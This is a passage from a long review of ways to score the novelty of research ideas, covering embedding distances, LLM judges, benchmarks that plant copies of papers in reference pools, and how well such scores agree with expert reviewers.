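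Scattered claims were harder to detect. The researchers had a model split each paper into about seven claims and reword them, then added each claim to the abstract of a different similar paper in the pool. Adding a quarter of the claims reduced the minimum distance for 66% of papers and left it unchanged for nearly all the rest. The average score fell from 0.230 to 0.211. Adding the remaining claims lowered it only to 0.206, probably because they went into more distant papers, which rarely became the nearest. The pool then contained every claim in the candidate, but the average score had dropped by only about a tenth. A filter with a fixed cutoff would seldom have changed its decision.

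The small drop was at least a response to the candidate's own content. When the researchers put another paper's claims into the same abstracts, the average scores for minimum distance and Relative Neighbor Density didn't change.

Putting all of a paper's claims into a single abstract lowered the average minimum distance further, to 0.187. NovaScore fell by almost the same amount in both cases, from 0.642 to 0.593 with scattered claims and 0.594 with concentrated ones. This is expected, since NovaScore checks each claim separately, whether or not the claims all come from one source. But NovaScore missed over a quarter of exact copies, while minimum distance missed none.

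When the prior work included an exact copy of the candidate paper, RAG-Novelty lowered its novelty score, a whole number from 1 to 10, for only 28% of papers. The score stayed the same for 53% and rose for 19%. RAG-Novelty retrieves ten similar papers but gives the model only their average similarity to the candidate and their average publication date. If the average similarity were 0.60 and a copy with a similarity of 1 replaced a typical paper among the ten, the average would rise only to 0.64, and the prompt would not show that one of the papers was identical. A different model produced a similar pattern, so Liu and Zhai blame the design. Even so, RAG-Novelty matched human reviewers' novelty ratings better than any of the other seven systems.

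The AI Scientist's model reads the abstracts it finds, and it did about equally well on copies and paraphrases. When a quarter of the claims were scattered, it did no better than chance. ARC found every exact copy but only 60% of paraphrases, because it compares keywords and titles and excludes papers below a similarity threshold.

SemNovel scored poorly partly because the benchmark changes the pool of papers and SemNovel redraws its map for each pool, so adding one paper shifts all the others. When the researchers kept the map fixed, its pass rate for distant fields rose to at least 99% on every task. The local outlier factor also improved on distant fields with fixed embeddings, but it remained poor at detecting paraphrases.

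Two systems needed separate tests because they don't give each paper a score. One was the Swiss tournament of Si, Yang and Hashimoto, in which a paper competed with its 19 nearest neighbours. Adding a copy of the paper worsened its rank in 64% to 72% of cases, depending on the task. Adding an unrelated paper worsened it in 66% to 77%, so the tournament reacted to the extra competitor, not to redundancy. Its prompt is about which paper a conference accepted and doesn't mention novelty.

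The other was *OpenNovelty* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), which gave the best results on scattered claims. It has a language model compare each of a submission's claimed contributions with one retrieved paper at a time. As in NoveltyScope, the model must support a refutation with quotations that a program can find in both papers. Zhang and colleagues accept that the system will therefore miss some predecessors, because they consider a false accusation more harmful to authors.

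Liu and Zhai tested OpenNovelty on 50 papers in drug discovery and 50 in code generation. It identified the planted source for 100% of exact copies, 96% to 100% of paraphrases and 76% to 78% of scattered claims, and didn't falsely identify one in any of 99 pools with nothing planted. These figures aren't directly comparable with the pass rates in the table, because OpenNovelty got credit for listing a planted paper as related work, even if it didn't use the paper as evidence against novelty. But its verdicts also changed, with the share of contributions it called refuted rising from 12% in the original pools to 98% or 99% in pools containing an exact copy. The test was small because each paper took about half a million tokens (words or word fragments) to process.

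### Taking the source away

A check that rejects everything will catch every old idea, so it also matters how a check responds when the source paper is missing. To test this, Liu and colleagues had a model rewrite 95 papers as 380 disguised proposals. Each check judged every proposal twice, once with the original paper in a pool of up to 20 papers and once without it. The papers appeared after March 2026, later than the training data of the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, so it could not have seen them in training.

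| Check | Rejected with source in pool | Rejected with source removed |
|---|---|---|
| Si, Yang and Hashimoto | 380 | 359 |
| AI Scientist | 380 | 91 |
| Version of OpenNovelty | 379 | 38 |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 |

With the source in the pool, the check by Si, Yang and Hashimoto rejected all 380 proposals. It rejected nearly as many without the source, so its verdict is very weak evidence of whether an idea is old. The AI Scientist's check also rejected all 380 with the source in the pool, but it named the original paper in only 292 of those rejections. ClaimNov named it in 366 of 367 rejections.

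The AI Scientist's check did much better here than in the earlier benchmark, probably partly because it had used GPT-4o-mini there, a small model from 2024, and had to search a much larger pool. When Liu and colleagues enlarged the pools to about 200 papers, ClaimNov caught 28 of the 40 most heavily disguised proposals, down from 35. Here too, Sonnet 4.6 both wrote and judged the proposals.

### Objections from real reviewers

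Planted copies are artificial, so Liu and Zhai also looked for cases where a reviewer had disputed a paper's novelty by pointing to a specific earlier work. They searched the reviews of 8,294 ICLR submissions from 2022 and 2023 for phrases such as "already been done", then used a language model to pick out the disputes. This gave 197 pairs in which the earlier work was already in the benchmark's collection. Adding that work to the pool should have lowered the submission's score.

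| System | Score fell | Score unchanged | Score rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum distance | 50 | 147 | 0 |
| Relative Neighbor Density | 67 | 126 | 4 |
| NovaScore | 47 | 103 | 47 |

Minimum distance registered only 25% of the objections. In the other cases the score did not change, because a new paper changes the minimum only if it is closer to the submission than everything already in the pool. The works that reviewers named had a median rank of eighth among the submission's neighbours, so in about half the cases at least seven other papers were closer. Similarly, adding a summary of Rawls to the pool would not change the role-blind proposal's score if a few engineering papers were already closer to it.

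NovaScore's score fell 47 times and rose 47 times, which is what random noise would produce.

Liu and Zhai suggest averaging over about 20 neighbours, which would include the reviewer's paper in over half the cases. This would produce fewer ties, but the changes would be tiny. If a paper at distance 0.27 replaced one at 0.33, the average over 20 neighbours would fall by 0.003. It would fall by the same amount if the new paper were on the same topic but contained a completely different idea.

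Smaller pools don't solve the problem either. In a similar set of 160 disputes with pools of 20 papers, Liu and colleagues found that the reviewer's paper was the nearest by embedding 37% of the time and among the nearest five 72% of the time. The embeddings contain relevant information, but a score based only on the closest paper discards most of it.

Many of the 197 objections may not be valid tests. A language model checked 50 of them and found that 86% were genuine disputes linked to the right paper. But when Liu and colleagues had people check 100 objections collected in much the same way, only 40 met both conditions. At that rate, about 80 of the 197 would be valid. The pass rates are therefore uncertain, but the explanation for the ties holds whether or not the reviewers were right.

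### Distant fields and missing references

Minimum distance, Relative Neighbor Density and the AI Scientist's check usually gave higher scores when the researchers replaced a paper's own pool of prior work with one from a distant field. ARC's scores almost never rose, because they were already close to the maximum.

Removing a paper's references from the pool is a finer test, since authors mostly cite work related to their own. Minimum distance passed for only 59% of papers, because its score rises only if the nearest paper in the pool is one of the references. Another test compares a pool of only the references with a pool that excludes them. Minimum distance passes this test under the same condition, so its pass rate was again 59%. Liu and Zhai point out that these systems are meant to judge a paper against its actual predecessors and still struggle to do so.

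The distant-field test assumes that the other field is irrelevant. This was nearly always true in the benchmark, where only 0.06% of the papers' citations led to the distant pool. It isn't true of the role-blind proposal, which should get a lower score against a pool of political philosophy than against one of engineering papers. A system that matched the proposal to Rawls's argument would therefore correctly violate the relevance axiom. Liu and Zhai acknowledge such exceptions and note that matching ideas across fields is much harder than spotting a paraphrase within one.

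### Why later work doesn't lower the score

To test temporality, Liu and Zhai sorted each pool by date and divided it into four windows with equal numbers of papers. Minimum distance gave a lower score against the second window than the first for 73% of papers, but a lower score against the fourth than the third for only 60%. The latest windows cover only a few months each, so there may be little difference between them to detect. Minimum distance put all four windows in the right order for 24% of papers, the best result of any system, compared with about 4% for a random order. The overall downward trend in scores was statistically significant in all ten tasks.

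The researchers then replaced the newest window with the same number of papers published after the candidate. Scores should have fallen, since later papers can repeat or build on the candidate's ideas, but no system lowered them reliably. SemNovel had the highest pass rate at 0.54, barely above chance, and its results on later work got worse when the map was fixed. The average minimum distance rose slightly, from 0.252 to 0.259.

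Liu and Zhai conclude that the scores respond weakly to the era of a pool and not to its content. Researchers' vocabulary changes over time, so a paper from 2020 looks different from papers of both 2015 and 2025. When the pool moves from old papers to recent ones, its language becomes more like the candidate's and it contains more of the candidate's ideas, and both changes lower the score. When the pool moves to papers published after the candidate, repeated ideas still lower the score but newer language raises it, so the score falls only if the first effect is larger.

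An alternative explanation is that few later papers had repeated the candidate's ideas yet. The later papers covered a median of only 232 days, and they included one that cited the candidate in just 22% of cases. When the researchers looked only at those candidates, the results were still close to chance or worse: 0.48 for minimum distance, 0.51 for Relative Neighbor Density and 0.28 for NovaScore. The AI Scientist's check reached 0.58, but on only 24 papers. These results make the alternative explanation less likely but don't rule it out, because a later paper can cite a candidate without repeating its ideas.

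Pool size can also make a metric falsely appear to pass. Relative Neighbor Density appeared to pass for 57% of papers when the researchers compared the later papers with the whole original pool. It passed for only 28% when they used a random sample of that pool the same size as the later set.

The vocabulary problem also affects an earlier test that used no novelty labels. In *Evaluating Research Novelty Detection*, Amplayo, Hwang and Song (2019) kept the prior work fixed and changed the candidates. They trained scoring systems on computer science papers up to 2010, then checked whether papers from 2016 scored as more novel than papers from 2011. They also showed four graduate students pairs of similar papers, without the dates, and asked which was more novel. The students chose the 2016 paper 42.5% of the time and the 2011 paper 8.5%, and had no idea in the other 49%. The best system, which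 tracked links between topics in citing and cited work, told the two years apart with 78% accuracy, compared with 56% for always giving the same answer. But a program that only recognized newer terms could also have done well.

For some uses, ignoring later work is correct. OpenNovelty removes papers published after the submission, because an author deserves credit for coming first. But a lab deciding whether to pay for an experiment needs to know whether anyone has already done it. If the idea came from a model whose training data ended a year ago, the lab most needs to check the papers published since then.

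### What the axioms leave untested

The pools contain one or two thousand papers each, far fewer than the real literature. In a larger pool, other papers are more likely to be closer to the candidate than its true predecessor, so minimum distance should produce even more ties. Liu and Zhai expect any system that fails their tests to do much worse in practice. All the papers are also about AI research, so the pass rates may not carry over to other fields.

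The researchers controlled which papers an LLM judge could retrieve, but not what it had learned in training. A judge that recognized the role-blind proposal as Rawls's argument from memory would give it a low score whether or not the pool included Rawls, and the benchmark would count the unchanged score as a failure. This probably doesn't explain most of the failures, because models seldom recall the specific predecessor. When Liu and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.6 no pool, it named the reviewer's paper first for at most one of the 160 disputed submissions. A judge can also fail to use knowledge it has, as in the cases Sternlicht and colleagues found where retrieved papers led GPT-5.4 to abandon a correct verdict.

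Liu and Zhai present the axioms as necessary but not sufficient conditions. Every test compares a paper with itself, so none can show whether a system ranks different papers correctly. Suppose we added a different large random number to each paper's minimum distance and kept that number fixed when the pool changed. Every pass rate would stay the same, but the ranking of papers would be almost entirely random. Testing whether a system correctly identifies the more novel of two papers requires an outside judgment, usually from experts.

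## Agreement with human experts

Experts often disagree about novelty, so no program can agree with all of them. We need to know how closely experts agree with one another to interpret a measure of how closely a program agrees with them.

### How far experts agree with each other

The largest sample comes from *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which examined 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. Given two submissions to the same conference, two independent sets of reviewers favored the same one 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That figure covers preferences between papers in general. On novelty specifically, Afzal and colleagues found that two reviewers of the same ICLR paper reached the same conclusion 62.8% of the time.

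Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, found the same disagreements when they built RINoBench, the benchmark that Schopf and Zyskind later used to test LLM judges. They started with 6,410 ICLR submissions from 2022 and 2023 and dropped the 45% whose novelty ratings differed by more than one point, either between reviewers or between the two types of novelty that reviewers rated.

Researchers mostly measure agreement in one of three ways. Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs in which two raters pick the same text as the more novel one. Mean error is the average gap between their scores. Correlation measures whether their scores rise and fall together:

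*r* = Σ(*xᵢ* − *x̄*)(*yᵢ* − *ȳ*) / √(Σ(*xᵢ* − *x̄*)² × Σ(*yᵢ* − *ȳ*)²)

where *xᵢ* and *yᵢ* are the two raters' scores for idea *i*, and *x̄* and *ȳ* are their averages. A correlation of 1 means that the scores lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means that they have no such relationship. Spearman's version of the measure uses the ideas' ranks instead of their scores.

Correlation and mean error can give opposite impressions of the same program. Suppose an expert rates three ideas 2, 3 and 4 out of 10. A program that rates them 7, 8 and 9 has a perfect correlation with the expert but a mean error of 5. Another program that rates all three ideas 3 has a mean error of 0.67, although its scores don't distinguish between them.

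The agreement between two experts is not the most that a program could achieve, because both experts make mistakes. If two reviewers each pick the better paper with probability *p*, and their mistakes are independent, then

probability that they agree = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

Agreement of 61% implies that *p* is about 0.73, so a perfect program would agree with either reviewer 73% of the time. Similarly, if two experts' ratings have a correlation of 0.57, a perfect program could have a correlation of about 0.75 with each of them. A program can therefore match experts as well as they match one another and still have much room to improve. But experts can share a bias, such as a liking for well-written papers, that makes them agree more often without making them better judges of novelty.

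### The right reasons with the wrong ratings

After a further round of quality checks, RINoBench contains 1,381 ideas. For each, an LLM condensed the paper into a problem, an objective and an approach, and combined the reviewers' comments into a single justification. Schopf and Färber averaged the reviewers' novelty ratings and sorted the results into five levels. They gave each idea, the rating scale and about 25 related abstracts to seven models, ranging from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5, and asked them for a rating and a justification.

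On the 277 test ideas, GPT-5 had the highest macro-F1, at 17.2 out of 100. No model correctly identified any of the 15 ideas with the lowest rating. The models' mean errors ranged from 0.93 to 1.04 points on a five-point scale, while a program that answered 3 every time would have had a mean error of 0.86 on the same ideas.

The models' justifications were much closer to the reviewers'. They covered 86% to 90% of the reviewers' points about what was already known and 75% to 86% of their points about what was new. The idea or the related papers supported almost all the models' points. Information Matters' *Can AI Really Understand Scientific Novelty?* (2026) reports a similar split on another benchmark, where models wrote clearly and found the main contributions but struggled with finer distinctions.

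A justification can include all the right points without showing which of them should decide the rating. The models also wrote far more than the reviewers. For every point that reviewers made about known work, GPT-5 added more than one other point that the related papers supported, and a long enough list will include most of what a reviewer says. The benchmark's design also made it easier for the models to match the reviewers' points, because Schopf and Färber kept only ideas for which every argument in the reviewers' justification could be traced to material the models would receive.

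The ratings measure more than novelty. ICLR asked reviewers to rate "Technical Novelty and Significance" and "Empirical Novelty and Significance", so a new but unimportant idea could get a low rating. Liu and Zhai found that novelty ratings from the same two conferences almost always matched acceptance decisions, which suggests that novelty and significance were hard to separate in practice. The reviewers had also read the whole paper, including its results, while the models saw only a summary of the idea.

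A program that measured novelty perfectly would therefore still disagree with some of these ratings, and one that only recognized strong papers could match them fairly well. This may be why RAG-Novelty matched reviewers better than the other systems in Liu and Zhai's tests despite missing most exact copies.

### What 6,749 scientists thought of AI-generated hypotheses

Bao and colleagues collected ratings directly from scientists instead of using conference ratings. They gathered 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences. An LLM extracted the scientific puzzle and its background from each preprint, leaving out the authors' own hypotheses. Another 26 models then proposed hypotheses to solve the puzzles. Each participating author rated five hypotheses about their own paper from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness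 to pursue them. 6,749 scientists took part, and 5,259 of them provided the 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

The researchers gave the same instructions and scale to three LLM judges: Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research, which can search the web. No judge's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any quality, so each judge accounted for at most about 12% of the variation in the scientists' ratings. The judges rated almost every idea in the upper middle of the scale, while the scientists gave weak ideas low marks. Encouraging the judges to use extreme scores increased the standard deviation of their ratings by only 0.33 points.

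A second test used 5,000 pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had rated. The table shows how often each method picked the hypothesis the scientist considered more novel.

| Method | Correct pairs |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, rating each hypothesis separately | 30% |
| DeepSeek R1, rating separately | 41% |
| o4-mini Deep Research, rating separately | 43% |
| Three leading reward models | 47–51% |
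| Gemini 2.5 Flash, comparing the pair directly | 53% |
| DeepSeek R1, comparing directly | 55% |
| o4-mini Deep Research, comparing directly | 61% |
| Model trained on scientists' ratings from all fields | 62–63% |
| Models trained on one field each | 60–69% |

Some figures are well below 50% because a judge got no credit for giving both hypotheses the same rating, and ties were common because the judges used a narrow range of ratings. The low figures therefore don't mean that the judges usually rated the less novel hypothesis higher. If Gemini was right on 53% of the pairs it rated differently, it must have tied on about 43% of all pairs.

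Scores based on text statistics, including *n*-gram novelty, perplexity and semantic distance, also did little better than chance. These scores compared each hypothesis with the puzzle and background that had prompted it, rather than with a pool of earlier papers. The result shows that a hypothesis far from its starting point doesn't necessarily seem novel to a scientist, but it doesn't test nearest-neighbour scores such as Relative Neighbor Density.

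The last two rows of the table are reward models, which learn to give higher scores to texts that people prefer. Bao and colleagues trained theirs from Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, using pairs from each scientist's ranking of five hypotheses. The training uses the Bradley–Terry formula:

probability that a scientist prefers *a* to *b* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*s*(*a*) − *s*(*b*))))

where *s* is the model's score. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts the model so that the scientists' actual choices become more probable, and an extra term pushes scores further apart when a scientist's two ratings were far apart.

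The researchers report that their models beat existing ones by up to 27%, but that comparison leaves out judges that compared the two hypotheses directly. One of these judges, o4-mini, did almost as well on novelty as the trained model for all fields. However, the judges' choices changed when the researchers rephrased the question, much as GPT-5.4's verdicts did in tests by Sternlicht and colleagues.

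The researchers also point out that their reward models exceeded the 61% agreement between conference reviewers. The two figures come from different people doing different tasks, so this doesn't show that the models are better than experts. The survey didn't measure agreement between experts, since the researchers asked scientists only about hypotheses based on their own papers.

That design also affects what "novelty" meant to the scientists. They tended to rate hypotheses as less novel when they resembled their own, which is reasonable for someone who has already published the idea, but a judge given only the puzzle has no information about what the scientist proposed. Agreement improved in most settings when the researchers gave the judges the scientist's own ideas, but no correlation rose above 0.35. The scientists also knew that the hypotheses came from AI, which may have affected their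 ratings.

### A preference for AI-written ideas

Bao and colleagues also had two judges rate the authors' own hypotheses alongside the AI-generated ones. DeepSeek R1 gave the AI hypotheses an average novelty rating of 7.30 and the authors' 6.20. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 and 4.36, a larger gap. The scientists rated only AI hypotheses, so the comparison doesn't directly show that the judges were wrong.

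*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* includes the missing comparison on a small scale. The researchers used LLMs to reconstruct the research questions that 746 computer science papers set out to answer. They then gave models the earlier papers behind each question and asked for five new questions. In 50 cases, two experts compared the paper's question with the best of GPT-5.5's five, without knowing which was which. They judged only which was less obvious, using the same rubric as two LLM judges.

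| | GPT-5.5's question won | Authors' question won | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The two experts agreed with each other in 60% of cases. An expert and an LLM judge agreed in only 22% to 40%, depending on the pair.

These figures overstate the experts' consistency. Both usually favored the authors' question, and given the shares in the table, they would have agreed 49% of the time even if their verdicts on individual cases were unrelated. Correcting for this chance agreement gives a Cohen's kappa of about 0.21, compared with 0.03 to 0.06 for each pairing of an expert with a judge. With only 50 cases, even the experts' kappa could be due to chance, so the clearest result is the difference in overall leaning.

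The way the study picked GPT-5.5's question may explain some of that difference. A judge scored all six questions together, and GPT-5.5 won if any of its five questions scored higher than the authors' one. A judge that ranked the six at random, without ties, would have put one of GPT-5.5's questions first 83% of the time, so Gemini's 82% is weak evidence of a preference for AI-written questions. The survey's average ratings are better evidence because they don't give the AI several attempts.

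The experts said many generated questions imitated the form of a research gap but were narrow and too closely tied to the background papers, problems the judges may have missed. An embedding score wouldn't have caught them. In cases with one background paper, the authors' questions had an average cosine similarity of 0.612 with it, compared with 0.590 for GPT-5.5's, so a distance score would have rated the generated questions as slightly more novel.

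The researchers asked Gemini directly to rate how closely each question was tied to a single source, on a scale from 0 to 3. The authors' questions averaged 0.47 and GPT-5.5's averaged 1.35, even though the researchers counted only the least source-bound of every five GPT-5.5 questions. Gemini could evidently detect narrowness, but its judgments of how obvious a question was didn't reflect it.

### Studies that found closer agreement

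The largest comparison with experts, the Metascience Novelty Indicators Challenge, produced a more encouraging result. It offered £300,000 to the team whose program best replicated expert ratings of novelty. According to Anajama, over 41,000 experts assessed 37,480 recent papers from all disciplines, and 30 teams tried to predict their ratings. The organizers did not define novelty in advance, so a new theory, method, dataset or discovery could count.

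The design avoids several weaknesses of smaller studies. According to Demes, the papers were a random sample, and the experts worked in the relevant field and had the full text. The teams never saw the ratings, and the evaluators didn't know whose entry they were scoring. The winning indicator, LENS (LLM-Evaluated Novelty and Significance) from Jülich, came first on most of the criteria.

Neither account gives a correlation or error for LENS, so we know that it beat the other entries but not how closely it matched the experts. Its correlation with their scores could be 0.3 or 0.7. The ranking can be reliable even if agreement is weak, because the margin of error for a correlation across 37,480 papers is only about 0.01.

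The ratings are probably noisy too. If each expert rated one paper, there were only about 1.1 ratings per paper, and one person's opinion would have set the standard for most papers. Sarah Otner, who led the project, told Anajama that the aim was to model what "noisy, disagreeable humans do". Ben Steyn of the UK Metascience Unit said that programs can detect the experts' consensus more reliably than an individual human can. This is plausible, since an individual's errors don't affect a program, but it needs supporting figures.

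Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) do give figures for a much smaller sample in *InsightPro*. InsightPro is a database that AI agents use to propose research, and it contains findings and open problems from 256,227 AI papers. To check their LLM judges, the researchers had three experts rate 72 ideas from 12 areas of AI research. Six systems, all running GPT-6 Astra, generated the ideas, and the experts didn't know which system had produced each one.

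The correlation between experts averaged 0.57 across six qualities: two kinds of novelty, contribution, importance, soundness and overall quality. GPT-6 Astra's average correlation with the experts was 0.59, while the weakest of the five judges, Qwen3.8-27B, averaged 0.43. Astra agreed with the experts as well as they agreed with one another on both kinds of novelty and on every other quality except soundness.

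The meaning of 0.59 depends on whether the researchers compared Astra with each expert or with the average of all three. An average is easier to match because the experts' individual errors partly cancel. If they used the average, Astra's correlation with a single expert would be only about 0.50, below the 0.57 between experts. With only 72 ideas, the margin of error around a single correlation of 0.59 also runs from about 0.42 to 0.72.

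Two other features of the study could have made agreement easier. The ideas kept each system's own format, so the experts and the judge may both have given higher ratings to systems that provided more detail. Astra had also produced all 72 ideas, so a general preference for AI-written ideas would have raised every rating without changing the correlation. The study therefore does not show whether Astra would rate a human idea fairly.

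One of the study's two novelty measures also depends little on prior work. It is a rating of whether an idea offers an inspiring new perspective, and the judge assigns it without reading any related papers. Liu, Yang and colleagues note that an idea can be highly inspiring even if its core mechanism is already in the literature. Experts and the judge could both give the role-blind proposal a high score and be right by that definition.

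Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, tested a judge with the same five-point scale as RINoBench and got much better results. Three PhD students rated 20 AI-generated ideas about language processing, and the researchers compared the students' average ratings with those of GPT-5.6 Luna. The Spearman correlation was 0.680 for novelty relative to the eight papers that had inspired each idea, and 0.504 for novelty relative to the wider literature, where the raters and the judge also had five papers from a web search. With only 20 ideas, the true value of the second correlation could be from about 0.1 to 0.8.

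Shen, Druckmann and Zou (2026), in *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning*, also found that a judge matched human novelty ratings about as well as people matched one another. They were testing a system that finds solutions by analogy. For example, it suggested that an algorithm for locating earthquakes could help locate the sources of electrical signals in the brain, since both involve waves that travel through uneven material to sensors on the surface. In a separate test, people compared these solutions with ones that a model had borrowed from other fields without working out an analogy, and chose the analogy-based solution as more novel 78% of the time. They agreed with one another moderately (kappa = 0.445).

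### Why the results differ

The range of novelty among the candidates probably explains part of the difference. In the study by Shen and colleagues, ordinary prompts often produced standard methods, such as AlphaFold for predicting protein structure, while analogies produced solutions that few people would think of. Almost anyone in the field could tell the two kinds of solution apart. In the scientists' survey, by contrast, all five hypotheses came from LLMs and addressed the same puzzle.

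When candidates differ little in true novelty, even a perfect judge correlates less with experts. Suppose an expert's rating is the true novelty plus random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the true novelty of the candidates has a standard deviation of 2, a perfect judge has a correlation of 0.89 with the expert. If that standard deviation is 0.5, the correlation falls to 0.45. The survey's figure of 0.35 is therefore weaker evidence against the judges than it looks, although their near-chance results on pairs show that they were far from perfect.

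Agreement also depends on whether the experts and the judge have the same information and use the same definition of novelty. The PhD students in the test of GPT-5.6 Luna used the judge's rating scale and read the same papers. RINoBench uses a similar scale, but its reviewers rated full papers on ICLR's own forms, and Schopf and Färber later converted the results to five levels. A judge can agree with people about how a short idea compares with a few supplied abstracts and still fail to predict what reviewers thought of the whole paper.

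Averaging several raters' scores also improves agreement. The PhD students' ratings were averages across three raters, while each set of ratings in the survey came from one scientist. The choice of measure can widen the gap further. A judge that always rated ideas one point too high would correlate perfectly with the experts but have a very low macro-F1, because it would rarely give the exact rating.

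Newer models seem to agree more closely with experts. In the *InsightPro* test, which compared every judge with the same experts on the same ideas, correlations rose from 0.43 for the weakest judge to 0.59 for the strongest. But even the weakest judge did better than any in the survey, so stronger models can't fully explain the difference between the two studies. The survey's judges date from 2025, and nobody has yet repeated the survey's test with a model like GPT-6 Astra. Zyskind has tried Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 on RINoBench, where they still avoided the top rating.

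The survey's low correlations come from thousands of scientists, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. The high correlations come from studies of 20 and 72 ideas and could easily have been lower with different ideas or raters. The evidence for close agreement is therefore weaker, but it also comes mostly from newer judges tested under better conditions.

### Philosophy, the humanities and other work without experiments

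None of these studies reports how closely a score matches philosophers' judgments of philosophical arguments. RINoBench contains only machine-learning papers, and Schopf and Färber warn that its emphasis on technical and methodological innovation may not suit theoretical work or the humanities. Bao and colleagues left out arXiv, partly because most of its papers are in computing and mathematics, where researchers rarely frame their work as testing a hypothesis.

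The social sciences are the closest field to philosophy with expert ratings in that survey. The reward model trained on social scientists' ratings picked the more novel hypothesis in 64% of pairs, similar to the results in other fields. The scientists rated AI hypotheses as slightly less novel in the social sciences than elsewhere. Bao and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the field's competing theories and contested concepts. Both are even more common in philosophy, but the hypotheses in the survey were still testable with data.

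The Challenge covered all disciplines, so its sample should include humanities papers, but its organizers have not published results by field. RAND Europe's *Metascience Novelty Indicators Challenge* lists applicability across disciplines among the topics for its planned policy workshops. LENS has been tested only on journal articles, so its results don't cover books, where much humanities work appears.

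*Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* analysed 99,245 journal articles submitted to the 2021 Research Excellence Framework, a national assessment of UK university research in which the arts and humanities are one of four main groups. In all four groups, ChatGPT gave higher average quality scores to articles whose abstracts explicitly claimed novelty. It also tended to rank these articles higher than the official scores did. However, the official scores were departmental averages for quality, so they can't show whether ChatGPT recognized new ideas in the humanities.

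It may be hard even to choose the right experts for such work. A panel of engineers might call the central idea of the role-blind proposal new, because most of them might never have read Rawls. If programs were scored by their agreement with that panel, one that recognized the idea as the veil of ignorance would be marked wrong. Political philosophers would recognize the idea too, so using them as the panel would reverse the result.

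## How much rewording alone changes each score

If someone rewords a text but keeps its ideas, its novelty score should stay the same. Liu and Zhai came close to testing this when they planted paraphrases in the reference pool. Other researchers have kept the pool fixed and edited the text being scored.

Such edits come in at least four kinds, which can be illustrated with a page of Rawls on the veil of ignorance. A paraphrase makes the same argument in new sentences. A change of format might turn the page into a numbered list of steps. Someone could also leave the argument alone and add a claim that it is the first of its kind. A translation into another field's vocabulary could replace citizens with software agents and social positions with roles, which would produce something like the role-blind proposal.

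### Paraphrasing mathematical solutions

Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, tested how paraphrase affects embedding distance. They trained a language model on mathematics problems without giving it the answers. The model wrote many solutions to each problem, and training favored those that reached the most common answer. Among these, it gave extra credit to solutions whose embeddings were far from the rest. The comparison texts were therefore the model's other solutions, not earlier literature.

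A solution that only restates another shouldn't earn credit for novelty. To check whether it would, the researchers had another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, polish the language and notation of 300 solutions to problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, while keeping every step of the reasoning. The rewritten solutions had an average cosine similarity of 0.834 to their originals, compared with 0.681 between different solutions to the same problem. The difference was highly significant, and the researchers conclude that their novelty signal responds to the structure of the reasoning rather than its wording or notation.

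The same figures look less reassuring as distances:

distance from a solution to its rewritten version = 1 − 0.834 = 0.166

distance from a solution to a different solution = 1 − 0.681 = 0.319

The ratio is 0.52, so rewording alone produced about half the distance that a different solution did. The significance test shows only that the two averages differ, not that rewording has a small effect. Zhou and colleagues don't report how much the two sets of distances overlap, so some paraphrases may have been further from their originals than some different solutions were.

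Even this comparison may be too favorable for a score based on the nearest text, because 0.319 is an average over other solutions and the nearest one will usually be closer. A rewritten copy could therefore look almost as new as an independent solution. In Liu and Zhai's pools of research papers, a paraphrase was on average a little under half as far from its original as the nearest other paper was.

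Averaging over more texts reduces the effect of rewording, but it also reduces the penalty for copying. Suppose an independent candidate is 0.319 from each of the ten solutions in a pool. A word-for-word copy of one of the ten would have a mean distance of 0.287, and a reworded copy would have 0.304. Rewording would still restore about half of the distance lost by copying.

However, different solutions to a problem often use the same method. In a separate analysis, a language model judged that only 11% to 22% of pairs of correct solutions used different mathematical approaches, depending on the stage of training. If the solutions in the rewriting test also often shared a method, much of the 0.319 came from wording and minor details too, and a solution with a different approach would be further away.

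To check this another way, the researchers sampled pairs from the most similar and least similar thirds, and DeepSeek-V3.2 judged whether the two solutions in each pair used the same approach. Its verdicts matched the embeddings for 83.9% of the pairs. The average similarity was 0.436 higher for pairs with the same approach than for pairs with different ones, a much larger gap than rewriting produced. These results show that embeddings contain information about the reasoning, although 23% of the high-similarity pairs used different approaches and 9% of the low-similarity pairs used the same one.

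The effect also depends on how much of the text changes. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 machine-learning papers in different styles, such as more confident or more hesitant, while preserving their content. Between 57% and 80% of the sentences stayed identical, depending on the style. The average similarity between each passage and its closest match in the other version ranged from 0.997 to 0.999. A distance score would hardly have changed, but some of these edits had a large effect on LLM judges.

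### Comparing answers instead of whole texts

One way to make a score less sensitive to paraphrase is to compare what texts say about specific points. *GENIE* (2026) presents a method that does this for short stories. The reference pool consists of stories that language models wrote in response to the same prompt. The scoring takes four steps:

1. A language model writes questions about the prompt, about 17 on average, such as whose point of view a story uses.
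2. The model assigns each question to one of six features: characters, perspective, plot, setting, social atmosphere or style.
3. A second model answers the questions briefly for the candidate and for each story in the pool.
4. The second model rates how similar the candidate's answers are to those from the pool.

For a candidate *x* and a question *q*,

novelty(*x*, *q*) = average of 1 − similarity(*x*'s answer, *p*'s answer) over the stories *p* in the pool

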